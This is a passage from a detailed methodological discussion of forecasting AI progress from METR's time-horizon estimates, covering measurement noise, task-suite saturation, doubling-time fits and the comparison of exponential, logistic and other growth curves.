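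They also found that repeated attempts at a task add less information than independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, a model would pass every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%. Running the same tasks more often is therefore a poor substitute for writing new ones.

### How much the tasks and their timings matter

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer might have trained on them. METR checked for this by refitting the curves to private tasks only. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

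Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem that its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had always failed. On three others, the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks and because the model does unusually well at this kind of optimisation problem in general. Still, a few problems of one kind added almost five hours to the estimate.

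The human timings are noisy too. METR found that 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four. In any noisy list, the highest values are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks. A model that completes them then gets too much credit.

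METR could not remove the noise from the timings, so it estimated the noise's effect by adding more, a technique called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It simulated 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels and refitted the curve to each copy. Adding as much noise as the timings already contain raised Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.57 on average. If removing the existing noise would lower the horizon by the same factor, the corrected horizon is 12 hours divided by 1.57, or 7 hours 38 minutes.

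That last step extends the trend to a noise level nobody has observed. In the simulations, the extra noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%. METR could not rule out any true correction from zero to 60%.

The table gives Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours under combinations of these choices. The uncorrected values below the first row follow from the percentage changes METR reported.

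| Success curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (published method) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Weibull (a lopsided curve) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The corrections overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't apply them as if they were independent. For instance, with a common slope, correcting for noise changes the estimate by only 6%. After the noise correction, the estimate hardly depends on the choice of curve but still depends on the choice of tasks. This is consistent with METR's conclusion that the mix of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

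Some corrections raise the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed human attempts into account, since a task that half the people fail is probably longer than the successful times suggest, and this raised horizons by 28–47%. If METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than the people a reader has in mind, by as much as individuals differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. An error shared by all models has little effect on a trend, though, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

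### Saturation

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. To calculate it, METR draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from which tasks are in the suite, but not from errors in the human timings or from the choice of curve.

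These intervals, in minutes, come from METR's January 2026 release, before the regularization fix:

| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 | 2.3 |

For the strongest models, the upper end of the interval moves further above the estimate, while the lower end stays about a factor of two below it. This happens because a curve is easiest to place when a model passes some tasks and fails others on both sides of its horizon. As the horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks, there are fewer failures beyond it to show where success drops off. The results still give a lower bound on what the model can do, but only a weak upper bound.

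The estimate quickly becomes unstable, as a simplified example shows. Suppose β is 0.6 and a model's results on 31 eight-hour tasks determine its horizon. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, the formula gives a horizon of 16 hours. At 70% the horizon is 33 hours, and at 80% it is 81 hours. Succeeding on about three more tasks raises the success rate by ten percentage points and at least doubles the horizon.

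Adding more long tasks to the suite narrows the interval around a model's estimate. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate under the older suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and 2.3 times the estimate under the newer suite, which had 31. In January 2026, before the switch to the newer suite, Kwa wrote in his note for METR that he had "no idea" whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

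The improvement didn't last. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it posted its 16-hour notice the same day. The suite had no task longer than about 30 hours, which is less than one doubling above 16 hours. Newsroom America reports that METR added far longer tasks in November.

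An 80% horizon is shorter, so it remains measurable for longer as models improve. For the same Mythos model it was 3 hours 6 minutes, well within the suite's range. But the 80% horizon is more sensitive to the shape of the curve.

### When an estimate is too weak to fit a trend to

Several warning signs are visible without METR's raw data:

- **The interval covers too much progress.** Claude Opus 4.5's interval of 170 to 729 minutes spans about two doublings. If horizons double roughly every four months, that is about nine months of progress. On the older suite its interval spanned 15 months, so the estimate could hardly show whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.
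- **The horizon is near the end of the suite.** An estimate of 16 hours from tasks of up to 30 hours depends on a few tasks, most of them without human timings. "At least 16 hours" is a lower bound, and a forecaster shouldn't enter it in a fit as if it were exactly 16.
- **Success barely falls with task length.** In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the researchers excluded a benchmark from their main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by a factor of less than 1.28. By the formula above, such a model's 50% horizon is at least 47 times its 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio is about 10, and about 5 was typical in the original paper.
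- **A few tasks decide the result.** If leaving out one kind of task moves a model by more than the gap between it and its neighbours, their order means little.
- **The estimates come from different releases.** The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. Even on identical tasks, new testing software changed o3's estimate from 94 minutes to 78. A series that mixes releases can show a jump that no model made.

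Dropping the weak estimates will probably make the fitted trend too slow, because they tend to belong to the strongest models. A forecaster can keep them in the fit as lower bounds, or fit the trend with and without them and report both dates.

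## Fitting a trend and reading off a date

Once each model has an estimated time horizon, the forecaster plots the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line:

*log₂ h = a + b × t*

Here *h* is the horizon, *t* is the release date in months from a starting point, *a* is the height of the line at *t* = 0, and *b* is the slope in doublings per month. Ordinary least squares sets *a* and *b* to minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The doubling time is 1/*b* months. If the fit uses natural logarithms, the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the slope, because each doubling adds ln 2 to the logarithm.

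A straight line on this scale is an exponential, and other curves need a different equation. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the method doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding about the data rather than an assumption of the method.

A fit to five of the horizons that METR published in January 2026 shows how this works:

| Model | Months since March 2023 | Horizon in minutes | log₂ of the horizon |
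|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 25 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 320 | 8.32 |

1. The average date is 21.8 months and the average logarithm is 6.14.
2. For each model, multiply its distance from the average date by its distance from the average logarithm. The products add up to 130.4.
3. The squared distances from the average date add up to 642.8.
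4. The slope is 130.4 / 642.8 = 0.203 doublings a month, so the doubling time is 4.9 months.

The line reaches 167 hours, one month of work, in December 2027. Without GPT-4, the doubling time is 3.9 months and the line reaches 167 hours in June 2027. GPT-4 affects the date this much because it is much older than the other models, and it alone supplies 94 of the 130.4 in the second step. It doesn't look like an outlier, because it lies almost exactly on the five-model line.

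### The crossing date

A forecaster who has a doubling time and a current value can skip the plot:

*crossing date = start + doubling time × log₂(level / current value)*

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, frontier models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week by November 2026, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, a horizon of 167 hours is 2.1 doublings away, or about seven and a half months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

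"About a work week" is too rough to show how much the starting value matters, so this illustration starts instead from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that estimate a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 is a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. The columns use three of METR's doubling times: 196 days for all models since 2019, 123 days for models since 2023 as estimated in February 2026, and 3.6 months from November.

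| Starting value | 196 days | 123 days | 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | October 2028 | October 2027 | August 2027 |
| 12 hours | February 2028 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| 66 hours | October 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |

Across the middle row, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 11 months. Uncertainty in the starting value moves it by 15 months in the middle column and by two years in the first. For a capability level this close to the current frontier, the date therefore depends more on the starting value than on the doubling time.

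For more distant levels, the doubling time matters more than the starting value. The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, so at 123 days per doubling it contributes 15 months whatever the level. The effect of the doubling time grows with the number of doublings still to go, and it exceeds the effect of the starting value after about five, at roughly 430 hours. For a work year of 2,000 hours, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 21 months.

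All the dates in the bottom row have passed. If the frontier was at about a work week (40 hours) in November, Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have been at 66 hours in February, so a forecaster can discard the top of its interval. The central estimate of 12 hours may also be too high. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, and if that took from February to November, each doubling lasted about 166 days (5.5 months), well over the 3.6 months METR reports. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but it fits METR's finding that reasonable corrections lower the 12-hour estimate to between five and eight hours.

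Kwa and colleagues argued in 2025 that the trend would still be informative if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten. The faster the growth, the less such an error shifts the forecast date. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so the shift is 23 months at their seven-month doubling time and 12 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

### How METR's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6

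In March 2025, the choice of which years to fit made little difference to a forecast. Kwa and colleagues found that growth from 2023 to 2025, measured without their shortest tasks, was within 11% of the rate since 2019. They mentioned a possible acceleration in 2024, but the evidence for it came from few models. By August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

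METR switched to the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks in January 2026. The table shows METR's doubling times in days before and after the switch, with 95% intervals where available. The later figures come from *AGI Progress Journal* (for 20 February) and the writer Dror Poleg (for data up to April), who both follow METR's published fits.

| Estimates | Models since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
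| Old tasks | 196 (162–223) | 165 (129–211) | 109 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 196 | 131 (107–161) | 89 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6, 20 February 2026 | 183 | 123 (100–149) | |
| Data up to April 2026 | 188 | 129 | |

Part of the rise between the last two rows probably comes from the mistake METR corrected in March, which had inflated recent horizons. The correction has little effect here, because using 129 days instead of 123 delays the May 2027 date by about three weeks.

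In the first row, leaving out older models cuts the doubling time by almost half, with no change in the tasks. In the second column, it falls by a fifth when METR changes the tasks. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised those of recent models, which made the fitted line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so that the two trends measure slightly different things. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days partly because METR could not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and reused their old values.

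In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, which put the doubling time at 3.6 months (about 110 days), roughly half the earlier figure of seven months. Most of this fall was already visible in January, when a trend fitted without models from before 2023 would have given 4.3 months. It therefore reflects faster growth since 2023 and a change of tasks.

The latest estimate also relies on weaker timings. Faisal notes that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. If these times are all off by the same factor, the slope doesn't change, but it does if the factor grows with task length. For example, nine doublings in 36 months is one every four months. If overestimated times for the longest tasks added a tenth doubling, the doubling time would appear to be 3.6 months.

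The fitted trend could also underestimate growth. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than an ordinary expert. The newest models' horizons depend most on those tasks, so their estimates would be too low. Only METR's unpublished data could test for this bias. ErnestScribbler's other checks barely changed the doubling time.

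### Choosing the first year

Fitting a trend over a long window includes more models and averages out more noise, but it assumes that GPT-2, from 2019, is still informative about progress in 2027. A shorter window makes the fit follow recent changes closely, but it also makes the fit follow noise.

A trend fitted to a short window can be badly wrong. In February 2026, *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days from the previous six months. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6 at that rate gives a month-long horizon in late July 2026 and one of more than 900 hours by 20 November, but the actual frontier in November was about a work week. The six months included only a handful of frontier models, and the interval for the last model's horizon spanned 3.6 doublings.

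The window since 2023 has a different weakness. It starts with GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes, in a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty barely rises with length. It therefore includes almost three doublings that required unusually little improvement. The existing tasks show no similar range beyond 30 minutes. A forecaster could start the window where horizons pass 30 minutes, but METR's older tasks would then provide little more than a year of data.

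Forecasters can misread which years a trend covers. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the January update, reports doubling times of four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for models from 2025 alone. These match METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the author seems to have read "since" as "after". The post averages the two to 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and calls this the current pace.

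None of this identifies a correct first year for the trend. A forecaster can at least choose one before calculating the date, explain the choice, and also report the dates from one longer and one shorter window. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6 with METR's January figures gives February 2028 using the trend since 2019, June 2027 using the trend since 2023, and January 2027 using the trend since 2024.

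### Choosing the models

A forecast of when any AI system will reach a given level should use a trend fitted to frontier models. METR fitted its older trend to 17 of the 33 models it had measured and the January trend to 11 of 14. A trend fitted to every model describes the typical release instead, and its slope depends on what companies choose to sell. For example, a company that releases a small, cheap model alongside its best one adds a low point at the recent end of the line, although the frontier hasn't moved.

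Selecting only record-holders also introduces bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measurement happens to be too high. The frontier points therefore tend to be overestimates. This bias is small when the intervals are narrow, but they have widened as models have improved, so the newest points are probably overestimated the most, which would make growth look too fast.

The list of measured models also has gaps, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models. Its results page, last logged as updated on 8 May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. If a missing model would have set a record, the measured frontier is too low until another model matches it. Such a gap at the recent end of the data makes the fitted slope too shallow.

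*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI and economic growth, projected METR's 80% horizons to the end of 2030. It had data on 32 models but fitted the line only to the ten with "gpt" in their names. That rule has nothing to do with the question being forecast, and it excluded every model from Anthropic and Google, as well as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which held the record when they came out. It kept five GPT-4 variants, counting GPT-4o, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in the same week as the much stronger GPT-5.

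The damage to the slope turned out to be small. O'Neill and colleagues report a doubling time of about seven months for the ten models, and all 32 give 6.8 months. But this was luck, since nothing about the name of a model guarantees that it lies near the trend. Their start in 2019 mattered far more. They project AI "200 times more capable than GPT-5" by 2030. Had they used METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023, they would have got a factor of more than 30,000, assuming that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% ones. (Either way, the factor describes the length of tasks. A model that can do tasks 200 times as long is not 200 times as capable in any general sense.)

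### Release date or first internal use

METR plots models by their public release date, but companies have them earlier. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, when Anthropic announced the model. The version it tested therefore existed at least 47 days before the announcement. At 3.6 months per doubling, 47 days of progress lengthens the horizon by about a third.

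If the lag between first internal use and public release is the same for every model, fitting the trend to internal-use dates makes the crossing date earlier by that lag and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time changes only if the lag changes over the period. Suppose companies held models back for one month at the start of a three-year window and for three months at the end. Public releases would span 36 months but first internal uses only 34, so the doubling time inside the companies would be about 6% shorter.

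Outsiders rarely know when a model was first used internally, so release dates are the practical choice. They also suit a forecast of public use, because customers can't start adopting a model before its release. A forecast of when a company could use AI for its own research needs the date of first internal use. If a forecaster fits the line to release dates, treats the crossing as the moment the capability first exists, and then adds a deployment delay that starts with internal use, the forecast counts the lag between internal use and release twice.

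### Why the regression's error band is too narrow

METR's January regression on models since 2023 gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time. A month-long horizon takes 3.8 more doublings, so the interval puts it between March and October 2027, which looks precise.

But METR calculates the interval by the same resampling it uses for single models' intervals, so it only shows how much the estimate of past doubling time depends on the sample of tasks and attempts. It doesn't allow for growth speeding up or slowing down next year. Such a change can be large. With METR's old tasks, the interval for the trend since 2019 was 162 to 223 days, while the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

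Another problem with the textbook interval, which O'Neill and colleagues use, is that it treats each model as independent evidence about the line. This gives them a narrow interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months from 32 models. But models released close together share training methods, hardware and sometimes a developer, and when one is above the line, the others tend to be too. Ten models released in one autumn therefore provide much less information about long-run growth than ten released over five years.

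A regression also assumes that the frontier will return to the line after a surprise. Some surprises, such as a lucky measurement, do disappear, but a real advance lasts because developers keep what they have learned and build on it.

### A random walk with drift

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond dealt with this problem in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), a study of falling costs in 53 technologies, including solar panels. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so next year's change starts from wherever this year's ended. To forecast, they take the latest value and add the average past change for each year ahead. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is:

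*K²(τ + τ²/m)*

- *K* is the standard deviation of the shocks in one period.
- *τ* is the number of periods ahead.
- *m* is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift.

The first term comes from future shocks. Each period adds a shock with variance *K*², so *τ* periods add *τK*². The second term comes from error in the drift, which is estimated from past data. An average of *m* past changes has an error with variance *K*²/*m*, and the forecast repeats that error in each of *τ* periods, which multiplies its variance by *τ*². The two terms are equal when *τ* = *m*, and error in the drift dominates when the forecast horizon is longer than the period covered by the data.

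The same model works for time horizons, with doublings in place of falls in cost. This series uses METR's estimates for leading models at half-year steps, starting with two versions of GPT-4, then o1-preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It mixes two releases of METR's estimates, which is acceptable for an example but not for a real forecast.

| | Mar 2023 | Sep 2023 | Mar 2024 | Sep 2024 | Mar 2025 | Sep 2025 | Mar 2026 |
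|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in minutes | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 19 | 60 | 214 | 719 |
| Doublings in the half-year | | 0 | 0.04 | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.75 |

1. The six changes average 1.28 doublings per half-year, which is the drift. Their standard deviation, *K*, is 1.0, and *m* is 6.
2. A 167-hour horizon is 3.8 doublings away, so the central forecast reaches it after three half-years, in September 2027.
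3. With *τ* = 3, the variance is 1.0² × (3 + 9/6) = 4.5, and the standard deviation is its square root, 2.1 doublings.
4. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, an 80% interval extends 2.7 doublings either way, a factor of 6.6. In September 2027, the horizon would be between 26 and 1,130 hours.

Repeating the last two steps for other dates gives a 10% chance of being at or above 167 hours by December 2026 and a 90% chance by August 2029. This 80% range is 32 months wide, while the regression's 95% range was seven months wide. *K* is estimated from only six numbers, and allowing for that pushes the late end into early 2030. Measuring more models from the same three years wouldn't narrow the range much, because *m* counts periods of time, not models.

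The formula treats the current value as exact. Claude Opus 4.6's interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, and including it raises the total standard deviation at three half-years only from 2.1 to 2.3 doublings. The increase is small because variances add, so the larger source of error dominates. The starting value mattered more in the earlier comparison because that comparison allowed for only three growth rates and no future shocks.

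The range may be too wide because some of *K* is measurement error, which doesn't build up from one period to the next as real shocks do. It may also be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction, which makes long forecasts less accurate than the simple formula implies, so they developed a version with correlated shocks.

The largest dispute is over whether to include the first year of the series, when the horizon barely moved. The last three changes alone would give a *K* of about 0.09 and a range of a few weeks. That can't be right, because each of those horizons has a margin of error of about a factor of two, so the similarity of the changes must be partly luck. Still, a forecaster who thinks a new period of growth began in 2024 has some reason to leave out the flat year. Including it means accepting that progress could stall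 for a year again.

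## Choosing between curves that fit the same data

A constant doubling time is an assumption, and other curves fit the same measurements about as well. In the five candidates below, *h* is the time horizon, *t* is the time since the start of the series, and *h₀* is the horizon at the start.

| Curve | Formula | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | h = h₀ × 2^(t/T) | Doubles every *T* for ever |
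| Exponential with a break | The same, but *T* changes at some date | Doubles for ever at the new rate |
| Logistic | h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Levels off at *L*, after an inflection point at *m*, where *h* is half of *L* |
| Hyperbolic | h = A / (s − t) | Becomes infinite at *s* |
| Shrinking doublings | h = h₀ × (1 − (1 − d)t/T)^(ln 2 / ln d) | Becomes infinite at T/(1 − d), if *d* is below 1 |

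The shrinking-doublings formula follows from the rule that each doubling takes a fixed fraction *d* of the time the previous one took.

1. The first doubling takes *T*, the second *dT*, the third *d²T*, and so on.
2. Together, *n* doublings take T(1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)). This is a geometric series, and it adds up to T(1 − d^n)/(1 − d).
3. If *d* is below 1, d^n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total never exceeds T/(1 − d). By that date the curve has completed infinitely many doublings.
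4. Setting the total equal to *t* and solving for *n* gives n = ln(1 − (1 − d)t/T) / ln d, and the horizon is h₀ × 2^n.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and *d* is 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. If *d* is 1, the curve is an ordinary exponential. If *d* is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The hyperbola is the special case in which *d* is 0.5, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Kwa and colleagues found, unsurprisingly, that a hyperbola fits METR's data poorly. Their result counts against acceleration that rapid, but not against a milder acceleration with *d* at 0.92.

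### What fifteen models can settle

Forecasters have roughly fifteen frontier models to work with. Choosing the curve that lies closest to those data points favours complicated curves. The exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, a broken exponential whose two rates are equal, and a shrinking-doublings curve with *d* set to 1. Each of those three curves can therefore fit the data as well as the exponential does, and will usually fit better even if growth really is exponential, because its extra parameters also fit the noise.

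Two standard scores charge for the extra numbers, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

*AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k*

*BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln n*

*n* is the number of data points, *k* is the number of adjustable values, and RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the points and the curve. A lower score is better. With 15 points, one extra value has to cut the RSS by 12% to improve the AIC score and by 17% to improve the BIC score. A break adds two values, a date and a second rate, so it has to cut the RSS by 23% under AIC or 30% under BIC.

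*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how language models represent time, used the penalties to compare curves. A piecewise-linear curve had the higher raw likelihood for some of the models, but a simpler log-linear curve scored better overall after the penalties.

These hurdles are probably too low for time horizons, because the formulas assume that every point is independent, which isn't true of models released close together. If fifteen models provide only as much information as seven independent ones, the AIC hurdle for one extra value rises from 12% to 25%.

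AIC and BIC also compare curves fairly only if the forecaster fits them to the same data, on the same scale, by the same procedure. This is easy to get wrong. A LessWrong post said that a hyperbola with a future singularity fits METR's data. A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, fitted both curves by the same procedure and found that the exponential fit better.

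#### Holding out the latest models

A more direct test is to fit each curve to the earlier models and see how well it predicts the later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves this way on four measures of capability. For METR's time horizons, the first fit used models up to January 2024. Epoch AI measured each curve's error on models from the next six months, then added one model to the fit and repeated the process.

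On three of the four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the most accurate forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a single line did best. When Epoch AI dropped observations to test the ranking, several other accelerating curves remained nearly as accurate as the best fit, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

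This is decent evidence that growth sped up in 2024, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the curves over longer periods. Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models would arrive and where to divide the data, which gave the two-line model an advantage no forecaster had at the start of 2024. None of the eight curves levels off, so the test could not have favoured a logistic. Six months is only one or two doublings, and most of these curves nearly coincide over that period.

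#### Averaging, and Moss's comparison

When AIC doesn't clearly favor one curve, a forecaster can average the forecasts from several, weighting each in proportion to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the curve's AIC minus the lowest AIC in the set. With two curves whose AICs differ by 2, the weights are 73% and 27%. Averaging guards against choosing the wrong curve, but the result still depends on which curves the forecaster included.

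Moss reanalysed METR's data by fitting four curves to the models' underlying ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve with a ceiling. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, which Moss treats as a tie. The table gives the mean date at which each curve crosses two time-horizon levels, with 95% intervals. The 125-year level comes from a forecast of when AI could automate coding.

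| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

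(The one-month dates are later than those in the previous section, probably because Moss counts a month as about 730 clock hours instead of 167 working hours.)

The three curves that keep rising give dates that differ by ten months for the nearer level and by two and a half years for the further one. Their average date for reaching 125 years is around the end of 2030. But if the S-curve gets equal weight, there is no meaningful average date, because the S-curve has a quarter of the weight and almost never reaches that level. A forecaster can then report only the chance of reaching it by a given date.

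Moss also tried a curve with a singularity. Fitting it to the data barely changed the dates Moss had assumed for the singularity, so the data held almost no information about when it would occur. Moss writes that the choice of curve shape depends mainly on priors, the beliefs one holds before seeing the data ("Your priors rule here").

Kwa replied that METR's data go back to GPT-2 and that over the whole range he would expect a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the models, their scores moved closer together, to within about three points. The older models also add a kink to the series that no smooth curve fits well. Like any test that leaves out results from throughout the series, Moss's scores mostly measure how well a curve fills gaps in the data, while a forecast has to extend past the last result.

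### A logistic that has already turned

Ge and colleagues make the best-known argument that growth is slowing. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and estimated that the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one places in early June 2025. The frontier time horizon was then between o3's 94 minutes and GPT-5's 137, and the curve typically misses the measured horizons by only about five minutes, so it levels off somewhere between three and four and a half hours.

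#### Base models times reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth could look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

*horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)*

The base term covers what a model can do without reasoning at length, and the reasoning term counts only for models trained to reason at length. Each term follows its own logistic over time, weighted by γ₁ or γ₂, on the idea that a new technology improves quickly at first and then runs out of easy gains. Larger models and more data drove the base term until scaling became too expensive, and reasoning took over after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base term and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning term. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

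They back this up with a theorem about any number *k* of such technologies, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance *α* of at least 2:

*f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)*

Up to x = 0, before any of the technologies has turned, *f* grows roughly like e^(kx). From there until the last one turns, *f* follows roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), rising more and more slowly. After that, it stays between a quarter and 1.

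This is because σ is nearly exponential well below its inflection point and nearly constant well above it. Each technology still well below its inflection point adds about 1 to the growth rate of the product. With three technologies, the rate starts near 3 and falls to about 2 once the first is well past its inflection point, then to 1, then to zero. On a chart with noisy points, the early part of the product's curve could easily be mistaken for a steady exponential.

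However, the theorem doesn't match METR's data very well. The growth rate of a product of logistic curves always falls, whereas the measured growth rate has risen. The fitted model can accelerate only because it switches on the reasoning term partway through. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of technologies, but another breakthrough would add a curve to the product and growth would continue. Ge and colleagues accept this, and write that whether to expect another advance as large as reasoning is a question for people who know the field.

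#### The error table

They compare the fits by mean squared error in minutes. The right-hand column shows the square root of that error, which is the size of a typical miss.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Product of two logistics | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product of two splines (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 minutes |
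| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The errors in this comparison are not directly comparable, because the curves were fitted by different criteria. Ge and colleagues chose the single logistic to minimise this error. METR's line minimises squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, and the three products maximise the probability of the AI models' passes and failures on individual tasks. This is why the product of two exponentials can have eight times the error of METR's exponential, even though it contains that curve as a special case (γ₂ = 0) and could not fit worse if both were fitted by the same criterion. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is not fair, and that their own models have more adjustable values and were not tested on unseen data.

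Measuring error in minutes also makes the fit depend almost entirely on the newest models. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of ten adds 0.09 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 188, about two thousand times as much. If error is measured in logarithms instead, the tenfold miss counts nearly six hundred times as much as the 10% one.

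Fitting on a logarithmic scale seems the better choice here. METR's margins of error have mostly been about a factor of two in each direction for both short and long horizons, so errors scale with the horizon. On that scale, the case for a logistic mostly disappears, because a logistic can only bend downwards, while the recent models lie above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Fitting a logistic to points like these will tend to give a ceiling so high that the curve is indistinguishable from an exponential.

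#### What happened next

Ge and colleagues' preprint is dated 9 February 2026. Its fit doesn't include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added on 19 December with a horizon of nearly five hours, according to the update log on METR's results page. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which fell to about 12 when METR corrected its regularization mistake on 3 March. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve) lists the paper first among examples of forecasters wrongly expecting a trend to flatten, followed by predictions about solar power and the United Nations' projections of falling birth rates.

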